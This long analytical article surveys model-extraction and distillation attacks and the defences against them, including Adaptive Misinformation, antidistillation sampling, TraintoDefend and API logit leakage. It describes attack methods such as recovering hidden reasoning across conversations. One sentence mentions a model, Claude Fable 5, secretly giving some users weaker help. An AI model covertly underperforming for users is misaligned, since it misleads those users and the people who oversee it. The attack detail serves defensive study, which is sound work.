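The attacker sends inputs to a model, records the probabilities it returns, and trains a new network to reproduce them. The copy only has to give similar answers, which is easier than recovering the original's exact weights. Developers routinely do the same with their own models in a process called distillation, which uses the outputs of a large "teacher" to train a smaller "student". Kariyappa and Qureshi cite earlier attacks whose copies reached up to 99% of the original's accuracy.

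An attacker can copy a model without having many inputs of the kind it was trained on. Someone copying a dog-breed classifier who has few photographs of dogs can use photographs of cats instead, because the probabilities the classifier gives for each one reveal which features it associates with which breed. KnockoffNets, one of the two attacks that Kariyappa and Qureshi studied, uses substitute images in this way. The other, Jacobian-based dataset augmentation (JBDA), starts with a few genuine examples. It alters them using the gradient of the unfinished copy, sends the altered versions to the target model for labelling, retrains the copy on everything collected so far, and repeats the process.

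Both attacks send out-of-distribution queries, and the defence relies on this. In a test on a CIFAR-10 classifier, the highest class probability was mostly high for ordinary test images but much lower for JBDA's images and for images from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different classes. Kariyappa and Qureshi widened this gap by also training the model to give every class equal probability on unrelated images, much as Hein and colleagues did with noise.

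### Blending in a deliberately wrong model

The defence runs each query through two networks, the protected model $f$ and a second model $\hat f$ that is trained to give wrong answers. The training penalty for $\hat f$ is $-\log(1-p_y)$, where $p_y$ is the probability it gives to the correct class. The penalty is 2.3 when $p_y$ is 0.9 and only 0.01 when $p_y$ is 0.01, so $\hat f$ learns to give the correct class a low probability.

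For each query, the defence takes the highest probability from the first network, $y_{max}$, and compares it with a threshold $\tau$. It then returns a blend of the two outputs:

$$y' = (1-\alpha)\,f(x) + \alpha\,\hat f(x), \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{\nu(y_{max}-\tau)}}$$

Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and there are three classes. Kariyappa and Qureshi set $\nu$ to 1,000, which gives these results for a confident and an unconfident query:

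| | Confident query | Unconfident query |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the true model | 0.97, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 |
| Output of the wrong model | 0.01, 0.59, 0.40 | 0.02, 0.28, 0.70 |
| Exponent $\nu(y_{max}-\tau)$ | 70 | −300 |
| Weight $\alpha$ on the wrong model | almost 0 | almost 1 |
| Output that the user receives | 0.97, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.02, 0.28, 0.70 |

With $\nu$ this large, the formula is practically a switch. At a confidence of 0.901 the wrong model still has a weight of 0.27, but at 0.905 its weight is below 0.01. Raising the threshold sends more queries to the wrong model, which hurts copiers more but also misleads more honest users. (The paper says that lowering the threshold does this, but its formula implies the opposite.)

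### What the copier and the honest user lose

Kariyappa and Qureshi tested the defence on four image classifiers. The KnockoffNets attacker could send 50,000 queries and gave its copy the same architecture as the original model.

| Task | Accuracy of the original | Images the attacker sent |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.4% | Handwritten letters |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 91.5% | Handwritten characters |
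| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | 93.6% | CIFAR-100 |
| Flowers-17 (flower species) | 98.2% | ImageNet |

They report that the defence lowered the copy's accuracy by up to 40% and the accuracy honest users received by less than 0.5%. They also highlight a copy on Flowers-17 with only 14.3% accuracy, not far above the 6% expected from random guessing among 17 species. But at that setting, the protected model's accuracy for honest users fell by about 7 percentage points, to about 91%.

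An earlier defence called prediction poisoning left the Flowers-17 copy with 63.6% accuracy for the same harm to honest users. It also mixes false probabilities into the output, but in the same proportion for every query. It chooses them so that training on the mixture pushes the copy's weights in a direction as different as possible from the one the true answer would give.

This mixture still contains a lot of information about the true answer. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, and the defence gives half the weight to a false answer that puts everything on the third class. The user receives 0.45, 0.03 and 0.52. The top class is now wrong, but the correct class still has a probability of 0.45, and the copy can learn from that. As Kariyappa and Qureshi increased the weight, accuracy for honest users fell to zero, while copies of the MNIST and Flowers-17 models stayed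 close to 50% accurate. Prediction poisoning also needs several gradient computations for each query, whereas Adaptive Misinformation less than doubles the computation.

Another defence adds noise to the probabilities but never changes the top class, so honest users lose no accuracy. It hardly helped, because the attacker could train on the top class alone. Adaptive Misinformation had a smaller advantage against JBDA. When the JBDA attacker trained on top classes alone, Adaptive Misinformation performed about as well as prediction poisoning or slightly better.

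Kariyappa and Qureshi did not test outright refusal. Suppose the threshold flags 40,000 of an attacker's 50,000 queries. If the model refused those, the attacker would still have 10,000 true answers to train on. Answering them falsely would mix 40,000 false answers in with the true ones, which is worse for the attacker as long as they cannot tell which are false.

The returned confidence could reveal which answers are false, so Kariyappa and Qureshi suggest adjusting the outputs so that both networks produce the same range of confidence values. That would also prevent honest users from recognising a false answer. Someone who photographs a flower in poor light can take another picture after a refusal, but has no reason to after getting a wrong name with normal confidence. The false answer is also less likely to be right than the unsure guess it replaces, because the second network is trained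 to avoid the right answer.

The figure of less than 0.5% comes from test images much like the training images, so it does not capture this harm. The method mostly harms people with unusual inputs, who are poorly represented in such a test. They would be in the same position as the users to whom Claude Fable 5 secretly gave weaker help.

### When the attacker has realistic data

The defence assumes that the attacker lacks realistic inputs. Kariyappa and Qureshi point out that someone with a large labelled dataset could train a model on it instead of stealing one. But an attacker might have plenty of realistic inputs without labels. Photographs of flowers, for example, are easy to collect, but naming the species takes expertise. Most of these photographs would pass the threshold, and the model would label them correctly.

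An attacker without realistic data could keep only the confident answers. Kariyappa and Qureshi did not test this attack, but they argue that it would take far more queries and that the owner could ban a user who sends so many unusual ones. They also criticise defences that track each user's queries because several users can work together, and their proposed ban would have the same weakness. As with altered images, someone who knows the detector can also search for inputs that pass it.

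*Black-Box Dissector* (2021) describes an attack that needs only the model's top class, and claims it can evade both Adaptive Misinformation and prediction poisoning. The defence also looks less favourable for honest users in the paper's CIFAR-10 tests. The model's accuracy was 91.56% without the defence, and fell to 91.23%, 89.10% and 85.14% at three increasing thresholds.

Other researchers tried to make altering outputs more effective. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022) found a way to disrupt the copy's training more than prediction poisoning does. *Isolation and Induction* (2023) instead builds the protection into the model's own weights, and criticises existing defences for heavy computation and poor trade-offs. The criticism about computation applies more to prediction poisoning than to Adaptive Misinformation. It is hard to say which defence is best because most of the evidence comes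 from people promoting one of them. A survey, *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), found no earlier comprehensive comparison of defences against model theft.

### Copying language models with ordinary prompts

An attacker can copy a language model's abilities by collecting its answers to many prompts and training another model on them. The prompts can be the same ones that paying customers send, so checking for unfamiliar queries is of little use. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives an example prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with complete reasoning. The prompt looks ordinary on its own and becomes suspicious only when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

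In that post, published in February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, Anthropic described larger campaigns in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The September figures below come from Infobae's report, *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

| Disclosed | Company accused | Exchanges with Claude |
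|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | over 150,000 |
| February 2026 | Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | over 13 million |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | over 151 million, May to July |
| September 2026 | Moonshot AI | over 23 million, May to July |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek | over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| September 2026 | Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million, June and July |

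Most of the evidence Anthropic gave in February concerned the accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and had identical usage patterns and coordinated timing. Anthropic matched metadata from Moonshot's requests with the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with MiniMax's product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The copiers used resellers that replaced banned accounts, and one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixing copying requests with those of unrelated customers.

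Comparing the text of prompts across accounts also helped Anthropic. According to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), over 3,500 accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba used the same fixed prompt to extract Claude's reasoning, which allowed Anthropic to treat them as a single campaign. At its peak, the campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day, or roughly 850 per account.

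A copying campaign can spread its queries across many accounts. OpenAI said in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, that it had stopped a campaign that began in early July and tried to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The Tribune reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* that OpenAI saw 16,000 requests with a telltale pattern from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. That is about four requests per user over two days, so a limit on individual usage would have missed them. OpenAI found a cluster of more than 15,000 users by following related prompts.

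Some of the copiers also had the realistic data that defeats Adaptive Misinformation. According to Anthropic's September report, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded their own customers' questions to Claude. Moonshot sent about 300,000 in ten days and presented Claude's replies to the customers as its own model's. A check for unusual queries would have flagged few of these questions, because real people had asked them. If Anthropic had given false answers, Moonshot's customers would have received them too.

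These accusations come from companies that compete with the accused. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that in July, Moonshot denied creating its Kimi K3 model by distillation. The article also notes that OpenAI gave no success rate for the extraction attempts. Just Security points out that outsiders can hardly measure how much a campaign improves the copier's model. The number of exchanges measures how much text a company collected, but it is weak evidence of how much its model learned.

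Even so, US agencies now recommend a version of Kariyappa and Qureshi's idea. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) advises companies to alter their responses subtly when they suspect copying. To find copiers, it suggests looking for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for usage out of proportion to the subscription. This approach doesn't assume that copiers send strange queries, but a legitimate heavy user could still receive worse answers without knowing. The advisory also says the copiers run quality checks to detect such countermeasures, so they may discard the altered answers.

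Looking for suspicious accounts also requires companies to monitor their customers. Xataka's *Anthropic ha pillado a China copiando Claude* reports that in March Anthropic quietly began checking for signs such as Chinese time zones and proxy connections. The company withdrew the system after a researcher discovered it and users objected.

### Answers that train a worse copy

Modern language models often write out their reasoning before answering. This record, called a reasoning trace, is especially useful for training a copy. A developer can hide it and show users only a summary. OpenAI does this, but attackers have found ways around it. In the July campaign, one method was to copy encrypted reasoning from one conversation and ask a model in another to write it out in plain text.

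OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, reports an internal test in which automated attackers tried to recover reasoning from an earlier prompt. Their average success rate was 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones.

Hiding the reasoning may protect less than these numbers suggest, because a copier can learn a good deal from the visible output alone. OpenAI trained one student model on exact reasoning traces and another on what users normally see, including reasoning summaries. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that the student trained on exact traces usually did better at first. After further training, it was ahead only at the largest amount of computation tested, and the other student did better with less computation.

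A developer who wants to show the model's reasoning can instead alter it so that a student model trained on it performs worse. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) does this as the model chooses each token. It uses a small stand-in for the copier's model to help estimate which tokens would harm a student trained on them, then makes those tokens more likely. Suppose the model would choose between two sensible next words with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If the second would harm a student more, the method might raise its probability to 0.7. The aim is to keep the reasoning plausible and the final answer correct.

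Users can often see the damage. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) found that the altered traces were often ungrammatical, with nonsense tokens and endless repetition. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) shows examples that switch to another language after a question in English. Some of these traces still end in the correct answer, so a test that checks only final answers would not detect the problem, but someone reading the reasoning to check a calculation would notice it.

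Later methods rewrite the reasoning trace after the model produces it. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) reports that its method works against students with up to 32 billion parameters, whereas earlier tests used students with fewer than 4 billion. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), a student trained on rewritten traces scored about 10% on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, close to random guessing. The rewriting improved the teacher's accuracy, while antidistillation sampling reduced it.

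A copier who notices the alterations can try to clean up the traces before training a student on them. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) changes the style of the reasoning, and reports that paraphrasing it with DIPPER, an older rewriting program, did not restore the student's performance on school mathematics problems. A copier can also change the training. In *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, 2026), students that gave more weight to the most useful examples recovered substantially more of the teacher's ability than ordinary tests had suggested. Against these students, defences that need a lot of computation had a much smaller advantage over a simple one that combines the teacher's predictions with those of a small stand-in student.

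*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that such defences fail if the copier then trains the student with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Its experiments with antidistillation sampling used a student with only 0.5 billion parameters, far smaller than a commercial model. The result is still plausible for larger students, because the extra training rewards the student for solving problems itself and can correct faults it learned from the altered traces. Copiers already have the means to do this. Anthropic found that DeepSeek was using Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning, and altering Claude's reasoning traces would not prevent that.

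## Making neurons alike to hide a network's weights

A student model trained on another model's answers only imitates it, but with some small networks an attacker can calculate the weights almost exactly from the outputs. In *Train to Defend*, Kurian and Aysu (2025) proposed what they describe as the first defence against this kind of extraction. Their method, TraintoDefend, trains the neurons in a layer to have similar weights, so that the attacker cannot separate one neuron's effect from another's. Existing attacks failed to break it within 48 hours. In November 2026, other researchers got past it by changing one step of the attack.

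### Reading weights from changes of slope

A neuron in a ReLU network is on when the weighted sum of its inputs, plus a constant called the bias, is positive. The network's output changes at a constant rate as an input moves, until a neuron switches on or off. The rate then changes by an amount that depends on that neuron's weights.

Take a network with two inputs and one neuron:

$$f(x_1,x_2) = 2\max(0,\; 3x_1 - 6x_2 - 3)$$

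With $x_2$ at 0, the neuron switches on when $x_1$ passes 1. When it is off, small changes to either input don't affect the output. When it is on, the output rises by 6 for each unit of $x_1$ and falls by 12 for each unit of $x_2$, so an attacker who sees only the output can tell that the two weights are in the ratio 1 to −2. If the attacker sets the weights to 1 and −2, the bias must be −1, because the neuron's sum is zero at the switching point. The attacker's version of the neuron, $x_1 - 2x_2 - 1$, is a third of the original, but multiplying its output by 6 instead of 2 gives exactly the same function.

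Other neurons do not affect the difference in slopes as long as each stays on or stays off. If they add slopes of 4 and 1, the attacker measures 4 and 1 on one side of the switching point and 10 and −11 on the other, and the difference is still 6 and −12. However, the attacker can no longer tell on which side the neuron is active, because a neuron with the opposite weights, active on the other side, would cause the same change. The attack therefore needs a separate step to find the sign.

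Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, turned this idea into a practical attack on networks with several layers. To find a switching point, the attacker compares the network's output halfway between two inputs with the average of its outputs at those inputs. If they differ, some neuron switches between the two inputs, and the attacker repeats the test on shorter and shorter segments. Once the attacker knows the first layer, they can calculate the inputs to the second layer and attack that layer in the same way.

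They used about 3 million queries to extract a 100,000-parameter MNIST network in under an hour. The copy's output differed from the original's by at most about 0.00000003 on any input. The attacker must know the architecture, be able to send any input and receive the raw output with 64-bit precision. At first, finding the signs took time that grew exponentially with the number of neurons, which limited the attack to shallow networks, but later researchers removed that obstacle.

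### A penalty for being different

TraintoDefend adds a term to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\text{loss} = \text{usual loss} + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)} \lVert w_i - w_j \rVert^2$$

Here $w_i$ is the list of weights entering neuron $i$, the sum covers selected pairs of neurons in the same layer, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Kurian and Aysu argue that protecting the first layer is enough because the attack proceeds layer by layer. The finished network has the same size and does the same calculations as it would without the penalty, so the defence adds no run-time overhead.

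Making neurons alike is meant to make them switch together, so that the attacker measures their combined effect. Suppose a second neuron has weights 2 and 1, the network multiplies its output by 1, and it switches on in the same small step as the neuron above. The slopes then change by 6 + 2 = 8 and −12 + 1 = −11, giving a ratio of about −1.4, which is wrong for both neurons.

But a mixture misleads the attacker less as the neurons become more alike. Kurian and Aysu explain the defence with two neurons that have identical weights, and conclude that the attacker recovers a wrong ratio. In their formula, though, the identical weights cancel out and leave the correct ratio. The attacker could then replace the two neurons with one and still reproduce the network. Mixing hides the weights only if the neurons are similar enough to switch together but different enough for the mixture to be wrong.

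Kurian and Aysu tested the defence on networks that earlier researchers had already extracted. These are the results for the networks trained on MNIST:

| Hidden layers | Accuracy without the defence | Change with the defence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 8 neurons | 70.34% | −0.32 |
| 2 layers of 16 | 74.40% | +0.74 |
| 2 layers of 32 | 86.37% | +0.83 |
| 2 layers of 64, first training run | 91.48% | −0.31 |
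| 2 layers of 64, second training run | 91.41% | −0.37 |
| 3 layers of 16 | 84.93% | +0.43 |
| 8 layers of 16 | 88.67% | −0.92 |

Accuracy rose in three of the seven cases, so part of the change may be ordinary variation between training runs. The networks were also poor classifiers to begin with. The MNIST model in Kariyappa and Qureshi's copying experiments was 99.4% accurate, and nobody has shown how much accuracy a network like that would lose with the penalty.

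Without the defence, the attack took between 14 minutes and 4 hours. With it, the attack had not succeeded after 48 hours, when Kurian and Aysu stopped it. They did not adapt the attack to the defence.

They also calculated the chance that a random input would put two neurons in different states, which would let the attacker tell them apart. For the least similar pair in the network with eight hidden layers, the chance fell from 0.74 to 0.0017. This drop overstates the protection, because the attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. The search halves its segment at each step, so about nine more steps can separate switching points that are 435 times closer together, provided that the outputs are precise enough.

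Kurian and Aysu acknowledged that the defence makes the search harder in practice but does not improve theoretical security. Aysu told NC State (2025), their university, that people trying to get around security measures eventually succeed.

### The step that had failed

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*, checked whether similar neurons really do switch together. Suppose the attacker has found a point $x$ where one first-layer neuron switches, and measures the slopes by moving a distance $\varepsilon$ in direction $\delta$ and the same distance in the opposite direction. Another neuron $j$ also switches between those two measurements only if

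$$|z_j(x)| < \varepsilon\,|w_j\cdot\delta|$$

where $z_j(x)$ is that neuron's weighted sum, including its bias, at the point. In the example, let the second neuron now be $3.1x_1 - 5.9x_2 - 3.2$, which is very similar to the first. Where the first neuron switches, at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, the second has the value −0.1. Moving $x_1$ by $\varepsilon$ changes that value by $3.1\varepsilon$, so the second neuron switches too only if the step is larger than about 0.03. The original attack uses steps of about 0.00001.

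Wu and colleagues tried 1,571 directions around each switching point that the attack found in six protected networks. With steps up to about 0.00003, no two first-layer neurons switched together. With steps of 0.0001, two switched together in 15 of 301,632 attempts on one network and never on the others. With steps of 0.001, this happened in at most 3.4% of attempts on any network. The attacker was therefore still measuring single neurons correctly.

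The attack failed at the next step, when it sorted the measurements. It finds many switching points but can't tell which neuron each one belongs to, so it groups the measurements whose weights match. The original rule compares two measurements by dividing each set of weights by one chosen weight and counting how many of the results agree. Each set has 784 weights, one for each pixel of an MNIST image, but agreement on only ten was enough for a match, however much the other 774 differed. A single false match also merges two whole groups.

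In unprotected networks, the rule made no false matches. In protected networks with two hidden layers of 8, 16, 32 and 64 neurons, it made 83, 337, 12,338 and 50,074 false matches respectively, involving every neuron in the first layer. Kurian and Aysu had noticed that the attack found fewer groups than there were neurons, but they took this as evidence that neurons shared the same weights up to scale.

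Wu and colleagues replaced the rule with SimBreak. It finds the single scale factor that best lines up two sets of measured weights, checks how much mismatch remains across all the weights, and requires the biases to match at the same scale. For the two similar neurons in the example, the best factor leaves a mismatch of 2%, which is easy to detect because SimBreak recovered weights with an error of at most about one part in 5 million. The new rule raised recovery of the first layer from 0% to 100% in all six networks. It needed about 27 switching points for the smallest network and 200 for the one with 64 neurons per layer.

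The result comes from a preprint and covers only small, fully connected networks that return their full numerical output. Wu and colleagues recovered the first layer's weights and biases up to scale and sign, but did not report extracting a whole protected network. Extracting the remaining layers is unlikely to be difficult, because the defence relied on protecting the first layer and existing attacks could already extract the unprotected versions of these networks. A stronger penalty might cause more real mixing, but if it made neurons identical, the attacker could use one recovered set of weights for all of them.

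Kurian and Aysu expected the defence to keep working as attacks spread to other kinds of network. Researchers have since published attacks on convolutional networks and on networks with other activation functions, but nobody has tested the defence on those networks.

### Rounding the outputs

The owner could instead leave the weights alone and return less precise outputs, in line with NCSC's advice. Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja tested this against the 2020 attack in *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, a student report for a cryptography course at MIT. The attack succeeded in 8 of 9 cases with 64-bit outputs and in none with 32 bits or fewer. Rounding to 32 bits changed the outputs by an average of about one part in 10 billion, so the protection seemed to have no drawback.

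They then adapted the attack by taking larger steps. Suppose the network rounds its output to three decimal places and the true slope is 6. Moving an input by 0.00001 changes the output by 0.00006, which rounding usually hides. Moving it by 0.1 changes the output by 0.6, and a rounding error of 0.001 is less than 0.2% of that change. The larger step works only if no neuron switches along the way. Coarser rounding requires larger steps, and if the rounding is coarse enough, the steps no longer fit between one switching point and the next.

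| Hidden neurons | 32 bits | 20 bits | 18 bits | 16 bits | 14 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 20 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The table shows how many networks the adapted attack extracted. The students counted a copy as useful if its average error was less than half the average size of the output, a generous standard. The best copies at 32 bits had errors of around 0.01%, while errors at 20 bits approached 10%.

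They concluded that rounding to 8 bits is safe and causes an average error of about 0.1%. But in a single trial they ran on a network with two hidden layers, the adapted attack produced a copy with an error of 11.4% at 8 bits and failed only at 4, which casts doubt on that conclusion. All the networks were tiny, with at most about 3,300 parameters, so both thresholds are weak evidence about larger ones.

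Storing the weights with fewer bits protected the network less than rounding its outputs to the same number of bits. The original attack worked almost perfectly when the weights had 16 bits, because the network's output still changed smoothly between switching points and the attacker recovered the rounded weights.

A network that returns several scores also gives the attacker several measurements per query. When one neuron switches, the slopes of all the scores change in proportion to the same weights. Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026) combined these measurements in *Beyond Scalar Probes* to reduce the effect of rounding errors. They recovered weights more accurately without extra queries, particularly from networks that use 32-bit arithmetic.

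Rounding was tested earlier to protect simpler models. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) found that rounding class probabilities to two or three decimal places weakened extraction, but that the attacker still did far better than with class labels alone.

### Returning only the label

If a classifier returns only its chosen class, an attacker cannot measure slopes directly, but can still find points on the boundary between classes by testing which side an input is on. In a ReLU network, this boundary consists of flat pieces (straight segments if there are two inputs) that meet at an angle where a neuron switches on or off. The attacker can work out the neuron's weights from how the boundary bends. Researchers at first thought that returning only the class would prevent exact extraction.

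According to Abad and colleagues' history of the field, the first such attack needed a manageable number of queries but took exponential time to compute. A later one took polynomial time, which grows as a power of the network's size. That claim may not be settled, because *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) cites a paper whose title includes the question of whether label-only extraction is "really polynomial". Returning only labels makes exact extraction harder but no longer rules it out, and an attacker can still train a copy on the labels.

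### Measuring the width of production language models

Attackers are far from being able to extract a whole commercial language model exactly. These models are much larger, and they take words as input, so an attacker can't change an input by a tiny amount. But Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used output scores to recover the width of several OpenAI models and the last layer of some. The width, or hidden dimension, is how many numbers the model uses to represent its state at each token. It often indicates roughly how many parameters the model has, which companies usually keep secret.

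The last layer multiplies the hidden state by a matrix to produce one logit for every token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than the width. GPT-4, for example, has about 100,000 tokens. The logits therefore cannot vary independently of one another. Suppose a model has a width of 2 and four tokens, and its logits are $a$, $b$, $a+b$ and $2a-b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the hidden state:

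| Prompt | Hidden state | Logits |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3, 1 | 3, 1, 4, 5 |
| Second | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3, 0 |
| Third | 5, 5 | 5, 5, 10, 5 |

The third row of logits equals the first plus twice the second. Any further row would also be a combination of the first two, so an attacker who sees only the logits can conclude that the width is 2. For a real model, the attacker collects more rows than the suspected width and counts how many are independent, allowing for rounding errors.

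OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but let users add a "logit bias" to raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. Carlini and colleagues used a large bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five. They compared each one's log-probability with that of the token that was originally most likely, and repeated this until they had enough logits.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
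|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. The recovered layers matched the real ones except for an unknown change of coordinates, similar to the unknown scale of a ReLU neuron. Carlini and colleagues knew of no obvious way to extend the attack beyond the last layer and saw no immediate practical consequences of learning that layer.

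They suggested that a provider could remove the logit bias or forbid users to combine it with log-probabilities, since having both makes the attack about ten times cheaper. A developer could also disguise the model's width by adding extra columns to the last layer and feeding them random noise, too weak to affect the answers much. In a demonstration, this made a version of GPT-2 with a width of 768 appear to have a width of 1,024.

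OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Accounts differ on what providers still reveal. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) described an OpenAI API that still offered a logit bias and the log-probability of the most likely token. A user could measure the gap between that token's score and another's by raising the other token's bias until the model chose it. In April 2026, *What do your logits know?* reported that Google Gemini and several OpenAI models exposed scores for the top 20 tokens. In July, Ellis, Wang and colleagues wrote in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* that most commercial providers now give only the log-probability of the token the model produces, with no logit bias.

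Ellis and colleagues showed that even this limited access reveals something about the width. They used strange prompts, such as mixtures of emoji and Braille, that make a model spread its probability over many possible next tokens. They sampled each prompt many times to collect scores for the same set of tokens under every prompt, and counted the independent rows much as before. On 32 open models, the estimated width was off by 23% on average. It was exactly right for four models and within 10% for twelve.

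The restrictions did make the attack much more expensive. Getting an approximate answer for a model with billions of parameters takes more than 200 billion tokens, which would cost more than $200,000 at $1 per million tokens. In 2024, an exact answer cost at most $800.

Hiding the scores completely doesn't protect the last layer if users can still add a logit bias. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, extracted the whole last layer of a small language model, again up to a change of coordinates, by observing only which tokens the model chose. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026), in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, found that an API that ranks tokens without giving their scores also reveals an approximation of the last layer, and that a provider can prevent this by returning only a short list of the top tokens.

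## Pruned and quantised models under hostile inputs

Developers prune and quantise models mainly to save memory and computation. In most experiments, compression alone does little for robustness and often reduces it, even though NCSC's argument against excess capacity suggests that a compressed model might be harder to fool. NCSC argues that attackers can exploit a flexible model's arbitrary behaviour away from its training data. Developers can keep much of a model's robustness if they first train a large network to resist attacks and then remove most of its weights. In language models, compression can also weaken the effect of training them to refuse harmful requests.

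### Why a robust model may need many parameters

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a model needs far more parameters to fit its training data smoothly than to fit it at all. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant $L$, the largest ratio of a change in the model's output to the change in the input that caused it. If $L$ is 10, an attacker who moves an input by 0.1 can change the output by at most 1.

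Take a model with $p$ parameters and $n$ training examples, each made up of $d$ numbers. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the law is

$$L \gtrsim \frac{m}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the labels, the part that can't be predicted from the inputs, and $m$ is how far the model's average squared error on the training data falls below $\sigma^2$. A model can get below the noise level only by memorising some of the noise. About $n$ parameters are enough for that, but keeping the Lipschitz constant $L$ small as well requires about $nd$. With a hundredth as many parameters as $nd$, the smallest possible $L$ is ten times larger.

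The proof starts with a single smooth function, chosen before anyone sees the data. In high dimensions, a smooth function has nearly the same value on almost all inputs, so it is very unlikely to match labels that are partly random. If the labels are +1 and −1, the probability that it matches all of them is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ noticeably different functions, so the probability that any of them matches all the labels is at most about $e^{p-nd/L^2}$. This bound is tiny unless $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$, which is the law in another form.

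The theorem assumes that the model's output changes smoothly with its parameters, that the parameters are not extremely large, and that the labels contain some noise. It also assumes that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, the property that makes smooth functions nearly constant, or are a mixture of groups that each satisfy it. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere have this property, but it is hard to check for photographs. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) found that without this assumption, a number of parameters proportional to $n$ may be enough, so the extra factor of $d$ may not apply to every kind of data.

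MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, so $nd$ is about 47 million. But handwritten digits vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways, so Bubeck and Sellke used an effective dimension of 15 to 150, which gives 0.9 million to 9 million parameters. In earlier experiments by other researchers, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. Bubeck and Sellke consider their estimate far more accurate than the old rule of thumb of one parameter per example, although the jump at 200,000 is proportionally about as close to 60,000 as to 0.9 million. They call the comparison highly speculative. The theorem concerns error on the training data and changes measured by straight-line distance, while the experiments measured accuracy on new images with a limit on the change to each pixel.

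Bubeck and Sellke estimated that a robust model for ImageNet, which has about 14 million images, would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. The networks that researchers had trained for robustness on ImageNet had at most about 1 billion. The estimate depends almost entirely on the data's effective dimension, which they assumed to be in the thousands. They also cite a measurement of about 40, which would give 560 million parameters, a size already in use, but they argue that the effective dimension may be higher than such measurements suggest.

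The law sets only a minimum size, so a large model can still be easy to fool. A developer could avoid the requirement by stopping training before the model starts to fit the noise. Distilling a large network into a small one does not avoid it, because the formula depends only on the logarithm of the large network's size. Pruning should not avoid it either, since choosing which weights to keep adds only a logarithmic factor to the count of possible functions.

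### Pruning a network that already resists attacks

The best-known experiments on pruning for robustness date from 2019 and 2020, and they start from adversarially trained networks. *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2019) combines the training with the pruning. The developer keeps a second copy of the weights in which only the strongest filters, groups of weights that each detect one pattern across an image, are non-zero. In each round, the developer attacks the training images, adjusts the weights to classify the altered images correctly, and moves the weights closer to the second copy. By the end, the weak filters are close to zero, so removing them changes little.

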